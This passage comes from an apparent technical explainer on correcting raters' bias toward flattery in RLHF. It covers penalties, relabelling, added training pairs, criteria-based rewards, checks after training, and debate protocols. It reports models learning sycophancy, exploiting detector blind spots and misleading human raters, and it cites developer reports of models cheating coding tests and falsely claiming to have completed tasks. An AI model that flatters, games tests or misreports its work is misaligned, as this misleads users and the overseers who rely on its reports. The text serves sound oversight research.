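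The team couldn't copy human debaters, so it designed substitutes, such as replaying the debate from the point where an answer changed. With AI models, a developer can save the conversation and ask a fresh copy the question. On the pay-rise question, a model's reply might justify "20%" as the sum of the two percentages. A rater can ask a copy what a salary of 100 becomes after both rises. If the answer is 120, the arithmetic is wrong, and if it is 121, it contradicts the original reply.

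Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in several debates, but these were informal trials without a controlled comparison. AISI lists repeating the result with human participants as an open problem and notes that later human debate experiments have left out cross-examination.

Cross-examination also doesn't help when nobody can find the fault. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime but whose factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then claim that the honest argument also contains an error somewhere. The judge sees two long arguments in which nearly every step looks correct when checked.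 Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for all the physics problems they were using.

### A questionnaire for one flattering answer

The invented questionnaire below applies these findings to the flattering reply on the pay-rise question, which reads, "You clearly have a head for figures! Two rises of 10% do come to 20%." The rater answers the questions in order and sees the reply only after answering the first.

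| Question | Useful answer | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What do you think the total rise is, and how sure are you? | "21%. I'm 90% sure." | "I'd have to look it up." |
| 2. Copy the reply's main factual claim. | "Two rises of 10% do come to 20%." | "It answers the question about pay." |
| 3. Check the claim. What did you do, and what did you find? | "100 becomes 110, then 121. The claim is wrong." | "It looks right, and I found nothing against it." |
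| 4. How likely is it that the claim is right? | "1%" | "90%", with no check under question 3 |
| 5. Copy any praise of the user. | "You clearly have a head for figures!" | "The tone is friendly." |
| 6. Would you send this reply? | "No, the figure is wrong." | "Yes, it's clear and helpful." |

Raters have to do the sum to answer question 3 properly, and doing it exposes the fault. The developer can also check their answer, unlike a statement such as "it's clear and helpful". Question 5 asks only whether the reply contains praise, because the experiment on choice blindness suggests that raters can't reliably say whether praise affected them.

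Wrong answers can be informative too. A rater who writes "20%" under question 1 shares the user's mistake, so the developer can attribute that rater's approval to ignorance rather than a liking for compliments. Another rater who finds the error under question 3 but still answers "yes" to question 6 has forgiven it. If the developer asked only for an overall preference, both raters would be recorded as preferring the flattering reply.

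The questionnaire takes much longer than a single click, so a developer might use it on only a sample of pairs, particularly those where a cue is present. It will work less well on questions that require specialist knowledge. A rater who checks a claim about surgery may honestly write that they searched for 20 minutes and found nothing against it. The developer should record that claim as unchecked, however much confidence the rater reports under question 4.

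## Training with the corrected score

A developer who has estimated how strongly raters favour a cue can subtract the cue's effect from the reward model's score, change or drop the labels the cue influenced, add comparisons that teach the reward model to ignore it, or build the score from a list of stated criteria. Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons have no separate score to subtract from, so the developer has to change the comparisons or how training uses them.

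| Method | What the developer needs | Common way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cue's effect | The size of the effect and a program that detects the cue | The program also reacts to something good |
| Relabel or remove comparisons | Knowledge of which labels are wrong | Too many reversed labels teach the opposite bias |
| Add pairs that vary only the cue | Rewrites that change nothing else | The pairs teach dislike instead of indifference |
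| Score stated criteria | A list that covers everything important | Good qualities missing from the list earn nothing |

### Subtracting the effect of the cue

In the running example, the flattering reply scores 0.4 higher than the correct one. Subtracting 1.4 from every flattering reply's score puts it 1.0 behind, which is the true difference in quality. Before training, the policy agrees with the user's false belief 30% of the time. The table shows how often it agrees after training.

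| Amount subtracted | Agreeing reply's lead | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 39% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 34% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.0 | −0.6 | 19% | 2% |
| 1.4 | −1.0 | 14% | 0.3% |

A rough estimate is enough here too. A developer who estimated the effect of flattery at 1.0 would still cut agreement to 2% at β = 5.

The right amount to subtract is the cue's effect on the reward model's scores, which may differ from its effect on raters. The developer can measure it by scoring the same replies with and without a compliment. If a compliment's effect is 1.4 on raters but only 0.9 on the reward model, subtracting 1.4 penalizes every compliment by 0.5, and the policy learns to avoid compliments even where they do no harm.

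### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

Shapira and colleagues set a more modest target, which is that training should not make the policy agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. On prompts where the user's belief is false, they replace the reward with

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda^\star(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

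As in the formula for amplification, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta\hat r}$ of agreeing and correcting replies. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing reply by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Agreement keeps its starting share if $m_1e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$, and solving this for $\lambda$ gives the formula. If correcting replies have the larger average weight, training reduces agreement without a penalty, so $\lambda$ is zero. In the running example $m_1 = e^{0.4\beta}$ and $m_0 = 1$, so the penalty is 0.4 at every β.

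Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction is the smallest that meets the target, measured by KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing reply by the same amount, so it changes only the split between agreeing and correcting replies. Within each group, the proportions are the same as under ordinary training, so the policy keeps the other things it learned from raters.

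A developer can calculate this penalty of 0.4 from the reward model's scores on the starting policy's replies, but finding the full 1.4 takes some independent knowledge of quality. The developer still needs to know which prompts contain false beliefs. The smaller penalty also only keeps the policy at its error rate from before training, with the wrong figure in 30% of its replies, while subtracting 1.4 produces the policy that unbiased raters would have produced.

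Keeping the proportions within each group can leave the most effective flattery in nearly all the agreeing replies. In an earlier example, correct replies scored 1, most agreeing replies scored 0, and 1% of agreeing replies contained unusually effective flattery and scored 3. The formula gives no penalty at β = 1 and a penalty of 1.08 at β = 5. With the second penalty, agreement stays at 30%, but nearly all the agreeing replies contain the effective flattery. The penalty is also hard to estimate here. A developer who scored 64 agreeing replies would have about an even chance of seeing none of the effective ones, and would then set the penalty to zero.

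Calculating a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the results may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that stops agreement from rising on average, though it can still rise on some prompts. Suppose the agreeing reply scores 0.4 higher than the alternative on half the prompts and 1.4 higher on the other half. At β = 5, a shared penalty of about 1.16 keeps average agreement at 30%, but agreement falls to 1% on the first half and rises to 59% on the second.

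Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, and they leave open whether a minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. They cite an earlier experiment as evidence that a penalty can work at all.

### A penalty from a linear probe

For that experiment, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Their probe read the activations of a reward model as it scored an answer, and gave the answer a sycophancy score $S$. They had about 400 labelled answers and held back a fifth of them for testing, on which the probe was right 94% of the time. They then scored answers with

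$$\hat R = R - \lambda S,$$

where $R$ is the original reward. To set $\lambda$, they generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and chose the value at which $\lambda S$ varied 75% as much as $R$ did among comments on the same poem. This rule keeps the original reward dominant. It does not measure the bias, so the penalty could be too small or too large.

For the test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on poems after the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comments made after the user gave an opinion were more positive than those made when the user gave none. The *positivity gap* is how often they were more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often they were when the user disliked it. A model that ignores the user's opinion has a gap of zero. Another model, Starling-LM, was more positive 70% of the time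 when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 points.

Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N on 300 poems, with N up to 32 and the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM. As N increased, the gap grew with the original reward and shrank with the corrected one. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the gap on 100 poems even without the correction, and the correction reduced it further.

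The probe's training data included comments on other poems, so poems were a fairly easy test. Papadatos and Freedman also selected among a model's replies instead of training a policy on the corrected reward, and they left the question of any quality loss to future work. Their result supports using a penalty, but not the particular size that Shapira and colleagues derive. Either penalty applies only to flattery that its detector recognises, which is one reason to check the policy again after training.

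### Changing the labels

Relabelling can have the same effect as subtraction if the developer reverses the right number of labels. In the running example, raters choose the correct reply 40% of the time when the wrong one flatters, but they would choose it 73% of the time without the bias. The developer would have to reverse 55% of the labels that favour the flattering reply, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.73. When the correct reply flatters, raters choose it 92% of the time instead of 73%, so the developer would also have to reverse about a fifth of the labels that favour it.

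Reversing too many labels creates a new bias. Suppose the developer reverses nearly every label that favours a flattering wrong reply, so that 98% now favour the correct one, but leaves the other pairs alone. The log-odds of the correct reply being preferred are then $q - w = 3.9$ when the wrong reply flatters and $q + w = 2.4$ when the correct reply does. This gives a cue effect $w$ of about −0.75, so the reward model would learn to penalise flattery. Removing only the labels that favour a flattering wrong reply would have a similar effect, because the remaining labels on those pairs would all favour the correct reply. Removing every pair in which just one reply flatters avoids this, but the reward model then has to learn how to score flattery from other pairs.

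Movva and colleagues tested relabelling on the LMArena votes in which users preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. They ranked the pairs by how strongly each showed this pattern, reversed up to 1,000 labels from the top of the list, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public test where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change detectably.

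A score of 8.9% is far below chance, so training on the original labels had made the reward model score unsafe answers above safe ones. Even after relabelling, the model was wrong more than half the time. The refusals at the top of the list were appropriate, but a developer might find needless refusals further down, which users were right to vote against.

Developers can also use other reward models to decide which labels to change. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight public reward models. All eight disagreed with the human label on 7% of pairs, and only one to three agreed with it on another 19%. Three people then re-judged 160 pairs and could also call both responses good or both bad. Of the labels that both these people and all eight models rejected, 64% were plain mistakes.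 In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred the reply that suggested asking the dog.

Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the labels that all eight models rejected. From the part of the dataset about harmful requests, they removed the pairs with little agreement, because both responses were often bad. They kept the other disputed pairs, where the disagreement seemed to be a matter of taste. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts. Ten other cleaning methods did worse, including some that reversed or removed labels using only the reward models' votes.

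This method can correct careless mistakes, but it is poor at removing a bias that the reward models share with the raters. If the raters favour flattery and the models score it highly, the method leaves the biased labels in place. Worse, if a careful rater chose the plain correct reply and all eight models scored the flattering one higher, the method would reverse a correct label. Yeh and colleagues also suggest having people recheck the labels that disagree with every model's scores, which would be safer because people could keep the correct ones.

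### Losses built for random flips

Other methods leave the labels alone and change the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. Many of them assume that random errors reverse every label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, which *ROPO* (2024) describes as the standard assumption. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a loss that removes the effect of such errors on average. One way to do this is to replace the usual loss $\ell$ with

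$$\tilde\ell = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{recorded label}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The corrected score, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the clean labels. It converts an observed preference $q$ into $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. On plain pairs with 30% of labels flipped, it turns the observed 59% back into 73%.

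On the flattery pairs, the new loss turns 46% back into 40%, which matches the raters' choices, but the ranking is still wrong. If the labels had no random flips and a developer mistook the bias for 30% random noise, the loss would turn 40% into 25% and increase the flattering reply's lead from 0.4 to 1.1. Correcting for random noise strengthens every majority, including mistaken ones, because random noise would have weakened them all.

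*ROPO* and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) point out that unequal flip rates for the two labels reduce to a single rate in comparisons. For example, if raters tend to favour whichever reply comes first, swapping the replies at random balances the errors between the labels. Swapping doesn't help with flattery, because the compliment moves with the reply.

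The flattery error is what *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls *instance-dependent* noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the content of the item. Let $\eta$ be the share of labels that would favour the correct reply without the bias. If the bias reverses a fraction $a$ of those labels and a fraction $b$ of the others, the observed share is

$$q = (1-a)\,\eta + b\,(1-\eta).$$

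All three quantities can differ from pair to pair. In the running example, $\eta$ is 73%. If flattery reverses labels only in favour of the more flattering response, $a$ = 45% and $b$ = 0 give the observed rate of 40%. A developer who knew $a$ and $b$ could recover the 73% from the observed rate.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) assumes that $a + b$ is less than 1 for every item, so that each label carries some information. The example meets this condition, yet most of the labels are wrong. The developer therefore still has to know the flip rates, and can't learn them from comparisons alone.

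*When Human Preferences Flip* uses a neural network to estimate the chance that a label was flipped, based on the content and the relation between the two responses. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the best weight for each possible label of a pair. These weights depend on probabilities that are usually unknown, so the paper uses the theory only to choose their general form. Both methods let a developer apply a different correction to each pair, but the developer still needs calibration items or an assumption about which features are cues to know how large the corrections should be.

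### Adding pairs that vary only the cue

A developer can also train the reward model directly to ignore a cue, by adding pairs of equally good replies in which only one reply has the cue. The labels on the added pairs should offset the raters' bias without reversing it. Suppose the existing data contain 100 such pairs in which the cue is flattery, and raters chose the flattering reply in 80 of them. If the developer adds 60 pairs labelled against flattery, the flattering reply wins 80 of 160, and the reward model learns to score the two kinds of reply equally. If the developer adds 300, the flattering reply wins only 80 of 400, and the reward model learns to penalize flattery as strongly as the raters favoured it.

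Labelling half of the added pairs in favour of the flattering reply and half against it is slower, but it cannot push the effect of flattery below zero. After 300 such pairs, the flattering reply has won 230 of 400, and the effect has fallen from 1.4 to 0.3. More pairs would bring it closer to zero.

In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added for their retraining experiment, the preferred response was always the one without the cue. They made these pairs by taking comparisons in which neither response had the cue and asking GPT-4o to add it to the response that raters had rejected. The preferred response was therefore usually better in other ways too, so a reward model could rank many of the pairs correctly without learning anything about the cue. They then fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

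On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The difference between how often reward models and people chose the version with more of the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to over-correction. The reward models had not favoured flattery or lists more than people did, so there was no excess to remove. With 100 pairs per cue, increases of four or five points could also be due to chance. Either way, a developer should measure whether the reward model favours a cue before training against it. The retrained models scored about the same as before on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, but Bharadwaj and colleagues consider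 the benchmark a coarse measure of usefulness.

### Scoring stated criteria

Reward models combine everything they have learned into one number, which makes a bias hard to see. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, instead built a reward from separate criteria. They had a language model turn the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

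The weights were estimated from rankings by AI raters that followed the same document, using three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, Google's open model, even though the document discourages sycophancy. It was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A developer with a list of weights can see when the reward favours sycophancy and change that weight.

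The grader judged sycophancy by comparing each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. A single response isn't enough to judge by, because a model may agree with a user for good reasons. Gaebler and colleagues then added a penalty for sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring of several candidate responses to each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on those responses.

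In the test, each model rated the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for written arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained even with large penalties, partly because a sycophantic response can still win if the grader mistakenly gives it a low sycophancy score.

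Gaebler and colleagues also tried preventing such errors by banning positive weights on undesirable behaviours and negative weights on desirable ones. The results were similar. This rule stops the reward from favouring sycophancy directly, but a bias could still enter through a related criterion such as warmth, if raters give that too much weight.

Leaving a criterion off the list can also block a bias. Another experiment used rankings altered to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned this bias and passed it to the models trained with them, which also recommended films along stereotyped lines. With the criteria-based reward, recommendations hardly changed. One criterion on the list covered whether similar people were treated differently, but none covered which gender benefited, so no weight could directly reward the stereotype.

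A score built from a list of criteria ignores any quality that is not on the list, whereas subtracting a penalty from a reward model leaves every unlisted bias in the score. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training may push a model towards behaviour that the list omits. They chose responses from fixed sets of candidates, so they did not test what happens when a policy can search for new ways to score highly. Changing the weight on one criterion can also affect other behaviour. A higher reward for helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more willing to assist with harmful requests.

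### Over-correction

Penalising agreement can teach a model to contradict people who are right. Papadatos and Freedman found that a probe trained only on questions of opinion gave a positive sycophancy score to any agreement, even agreement that the Earth is round. They added examples in which the user says whether a film review is positive or negative, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

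Suppose a user correctly writes that the two pay rises come to 21%. A plain reply that confirms this is 1.0 better than one that disputes it. If the detector reacts to agreement instead of compliments, subtracting 1.4 from the correct reply's score puts it 0.4 behind. At β = 5, a policy that started with 70% correct replies would end with 24%, the same as when raters' liking for flattery went uncorrected. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by applying their penalty only where the user's belief is false, but this doesn't help when nobody knows whether the user is right.

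Correcting for a cue can also remove useful information when the cue tends to accompany real quality. In the earlier example, raters who cared only about completeness preferred the longer answer 59% of the time. A developer might mistake this for a length bias and subtract 0.37 from the longer answers' scores, when the right amount is zero. If the reward model can't detect completeness, it can use length as a proxy and pick the more complete answer 70% of the time, but without length it would do no better than chance.

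The same caution applies to relabelling. Reversing the Community Alignment labels where annotators rejected off-topic advice on sustainability, for example, would teach a model to give people advice they didn't ask for.

One remedy is to define the cue more narrowly, so that it covers only the excess. For example, penalising overstated certainty instead of all confident wording lets a model stay confident when it has good evidence. Gaebler and colleagues similarly score excessive harshness and excessive softness in feedback as separate criteria, so a developer can penalise both. On a single scale from soft to harsh, any penalty on softness would reward harshness.

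## Checking the trained model for errors the rater model missed

A correction that removes most of a bias from old data can still fail after training, because training makes whatever the correction missed more common. In the running example, suppose a detector flags four-fifths of flattering replies, and the developer subtracts the full 1.4 from the score of each flagged reply. The detector might catch open compliments and miss replies that begin "as you rightly say". Before training, it flags 24% of the policy's replies and misses another 6% that flatter. The remaining 70% are correct. After the correction, flagged replies score 1.0 below correct ones, but missed ones still score 0.4 above them.

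Training multiplies the weight of flagged replies by $e^{-\beta}$ and the weight of missed ones by $e^{0.4\beta}$, so the share of replies that agree with the user's false belief becomes

$$\frac{0.24\,e^{-\beta} + 0.06\,e^{0.4\beta}}{0.7 + 0.24\,e^{-\beta} + 0.06\,e^{0.4\beta}}.$$

| β | Flattering, flagged | Flattering, missed | All agreeing replies | Mean corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
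| 0 | 24% | 6% | 30% | −0.22 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 39% | 39% | 0.15 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 82% | 82% | 0.33 |

At β = 1 the correction works fairly well, since without it the policy would agree with false beliefs 39% of the time. At β = 5 the policy agrees with them more often than before training, and at β = 10 the small error that the correction missed dominates the policy's behaviour. The developer can't see this from its metrics, because the corrected score rises at every step and flagged flattery almost disappears.

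A better detector delays the problem. If it caught 99% of flattering replies, agreement at β = 10 would be 19%. But each tenfold cut in the share it misses lets the developer raise β by only about 5.8 before the damage returns to the same level. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector of agreement to be noisy and to work less well as the policy's replies change. They warn that a policy trained against it may exploit its mistakes. Users often only imply their views, and a reply can support a view through its choice of facts, so soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality.

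### Fresh calibration items

The developer diagnosed the raters using calibration items from an earlier policy. Those items contain few of the replies that now matter, so new items should come from the trained model's outputs. The developer sets aside prompts with known answers before training, has the trained model answer them, and checks its replies against the answer key instead of asking raters whether the replies are correct. People then look for flattery in a random sample that includes replies the detector passed.

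In the example, the detector catches 80% of flattering replies before training, 50% at β = 1 and 0.4% at β = 5. The detector hasn't changed, but training has shifted the policy towards flattery that the detector misses. A developer who examined only flagged replies would not see this shift.

Even a careful sample can miss rare cues. A sample of 300 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a kind of flattery that appears in 1% of replies, but only a 26% chance if it appears in 0.1%. One remedy is to train an extra copy of the model under more pressure than the developer intends to use, and search its replies. A missed kind of flattery that starts at 0.1% of replies, with the same lead of 0.4, reaches about 7% at β = 10, so 300 replies would contain about 22 cases.

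Detectors tested on deliberately misbehaving models also need testing on the model they will be used to check. Wen and colleagues tried a probe on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs on cue, and it ranked a flawed program as more suspect than a sound one 99.3% of the time. On the programs from their own RLHF experiment, the probe did little better than guessing.

### Approval and accuracy as pressure rises

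Developers usually watch the proxy score, but they also need to plot fresh raters' approval and accuracy against the answer key at each level of pressure. If the score rises while approval falls, the policy has found a fault in the reward model that people can see. Wen and colleagues consider this the less harmful case, because people can still reject the bad outputs. If approval stays the same or rises while accuracy falls, the policy is exploiting errors that the raters make.

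Suppose fresh raters compare each of the model's replies with a plain correct one, and they choose the model's reply 60% of the time when it is flattering but wrong and half the time when it is also plain and correct.

| β | Raters' approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 70% |
| 1 | 52% | 80% |
| 5 | 54% | 61% |
| 10 | 58% | 18% |

With 400 comparisons at each β, chance can move each approval figure by about five points, so the developer could learn almost nothing from approval alone. The fall in accuracy would be clear from the same number of replies.

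Wen and colleagues' study of question-answering and programming shows a useful way to make this comparison. They measured how often people accepted wrong outputs using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, because otherwise a change in which questions it got wrong could look like a change in how persuasive it was. They also asked readers how confident they were. After training, readers accepted more wrong arguments with 100% confidence, so a developer could not have relied on raters' doubts as a warning. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original's often failed the first one.

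They warn that spot checks can miss the problem too, because the human developers who do them can be misled in the same way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found no support for the original claims in their re-run. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post that presents their critique, describes the contrary evidence as "not comprehensive". The dispute casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on the method of measuring it.

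Applying best-of-N to the starting policy with the corrected score gives a developer an early version of the plot without any training. In the running example, agreement falls from 30% to 17% with two draws, then rises to 22% with four, 39% with eight and 86% with 32. A curve that falls and then rises suggests that the correction has missed something. A flat curve is weaker evidence that it has missed nothing, because best-of-N can only select replies that the starting policy already produces, whereas training can make very rare ones common.

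### New cues and a new rater model

Once accuracy and approval diverge, the developer needs to find out what the raters are responding to. A good first step is to compare the trained model's wrong replies that raters accepted with those they rejected. The developer can look for differences between the two groups using the same regressions and sparse autoencoders that find features in preference data.

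Raters' comments can suggest errors that the rater model may have missed. One evaluator in Wen and colleagues' study accepted a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had invented the statistics. Raters don't reliably know what influenced them, so the developer should then test the effect of invented statistics on raters, using pairs of replies that differ only in whether they contain them.

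Developers can also train a second model to search for errors. *Can we trust the judge* describes a proposal by Buhl and colleagues (2025) to hold one model fixed and train an opponent against it to find flaws a human judge might miss. Rewarding the opponent for persuading the judge would bring back the original problem, so where an answer key exists, it is safer to reward the opponent only for finding real flaws.

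The next step is to refit the rater model on the new replies. In the example, the old model treats a missed flattering reply as plain, and so predicts that raters will choose that reply over a correct one 27% of the time, but they choose it 60% of the time. With 100 judgements the margin of error is about ten points, so the 33-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the log-odds scale the gap is 1.4, which is the size of the missing term.

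The table sets out the main ways a correction fails and how each one shows up.

| Measurement on the trained model's replies | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags little, but people still find flattery | The detector misses some kinds | Retrain it on the missed replies |
| Raters choose flagged replies more often than the rater model predicts | The policy has learned stronger flattery | Estimate the cue's effect again |
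| Raters accept wrong replies that contain no listed cue | There is an unlisted cue, or raters can't see the fault | Search for cues, and retest with more time or help |
| The model disputes users who are right | Over-correction | Define the cue more narrowly |
| The score rises but fresh raters like the replies less | The reward model is wrong about unfamiliar replies | Collect comparisons of the new replies |

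### When to stop

The developer should set a stopping rule before training, so that a high score can't influence the choice of rule. For example, the developer can raise β in steps, test accuracy on fresh items after each step, and return to the most accurate earlier step once accuracy has fallen by more than the margin of error, regardless of any change in score or approval. In the running example, accuracy peaks at 81% near β = 1.6 and falls back to its starting value of 70% by about β = 4. With 400 items per step, each measurement near the peak has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

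This rule should apply separately to prompts where the user is mistaken, because gains on other prompts can hide a loss on these. The developer also needs a final set of items that wasn't used to choose the step, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours one that looks good partly by chance. This is the same selection effect on a smaller scale.

Repeating the correction brings steady but limited progress. Suppose that in each round the developer finds four-fifths of the flattery that earlier rounds missed, then retrains from the starting policy. After one, two and three rounds, agreement is 39%, 11% and 3% at β = 5, and 82%, 48% and 16% at β = 10. If new cues still appear in every round, lower pressure is probably the better remedy. At β = 1, the first round lowers agreement to 20%, and a perfect correction would lower it only to 14%.

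### Tasks without a known answer

Some important tasks have no answer key. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to have AI agents do the research meant to show whether later AI systems are safe. Much of this work consists of what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Research could then pass extensive checks and still wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

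Review alone makes subtle errors a larger share of those that remain. For example, if 9% of findings contain an obvious error and 1% a subtle one, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, then 0.9% of the original findings have an uncaught error of each kind. Subtle errors have gone from a tenth of all errors to half. Training on the reviewers' approval then makes the accepted errors more common, as it did with missed flattery.

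Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but do not measure it. Their figures come from AI developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misbehave on hard tasks, but they include only errors the developers caught, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. They also do not measure their claim that the problem is worse for AI agents than for human researchers, whose careers also depend on pleasing reviewers. The disputed results of Wen and colleagues are closer to a direct test, though only for short questions and programs.

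AI agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They may also make the same mistakes as each other, because they share training data and weights. If ten papers each provide independent evidence that doubles the odds that a system is safe, together they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if all ten rest on one mistaken assumption, they may provide no evidence at all. Similarly, if a developer checks a model with several AI judges trained on the same ratings, the judges may all miss the same errors.

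For these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on substitute tasks whose answers are known. One is a task that a specialist can check but the rater cannot. Another is research completed after the model's training data ends, so the result exists but the model hasn't seen it. They also suggest having one team use a model to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. In each case, the developer can count the errors that reviewers accept.

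Success on a substitute doesn't guarantee success on the real task, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this transfer directly without a way to judge the real task. Recchia and colleagues partly credit earlier successes of oversight to the raters' advantage in knowledge, which raters may also lose. Where only substitutes are available, weak optimisation is the cautious choice. In the running example, the missed 6% grows only to 10% at β = 1.

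### Errors in unknown places

Another response is to assume that some errors remain and design a procedure that tolerates them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) does this for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a person judges the outcome. Each side can attack the weakest step in the other's case until the dispute narrows to a claim simple enough for the person to judge directly.

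Mathematical studies of debate usually imagine a long procedure that consults people at many points and would give a safe answer if somebody carried it out in full. Debate is a way to check this procedure while asking people only a few questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) models human judgement as an oracle that answers these questions, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that such formal analyses treat people's answers as correct by definition. If the people are biased, the debate can at best establish what they would have said. Irving similarly notes in a comment that systematic bias can make the full procedure unsafe before anyone trains a debater.

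Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows which ones. Irving leaves errors whose location is known, such as a measured taste for flattery, to other methods. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions under $\mu$. Whenever the debate relies on a person's answer to one of these questions, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement still holds no matter which fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions people get wrong.

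*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a debater loses outright if the opponent shows that their argument is too sensitive to small errors. In one example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because a majority of 99 published papers support it. If 66 of them do, Bob has to overturn 17 judgements to reverse the majority, but if only 50 do, he has to overturn just one, and Alice loses if he shows this. The rule also makes lies easier to catch. If Alice says 66 papers support the assumption when fewer than half of the 99 do, at least 17 of the 66 don't, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random.

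Irving warns that his proposal is misleading until someone specifies $\mu$. In the example, if $\mu$ covers only the 99 papers and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, Bob can overturn nine judgements and the argument with 66 papers still stands. If $\mu$ covers a million questions equally, even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01% lets him overturn 100 judgements, enough to change all 99 about the papers.

The distribution $\mu$ could be either the *natural* distribution, the questions people normally face, or the *induced* distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to people. Debaters might steer towards questions that are rare in ordinary life but that people usually get wrong, so a low error rate on natural questions would give little protection. A developer can learn the induced distribution by observing trained debaters, but still has to assume people's error rate on it.

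The flattery example has the same problem. The corrected score overrates 6% of the starting policy's replies, 39% of the trained policy's replies at β = 5, and 82% at β = 10. If a developer measured errors before training and set $\varepsilon$ at 10%, that value would be right for the starting policy's replies but far too low for the trained policy's.

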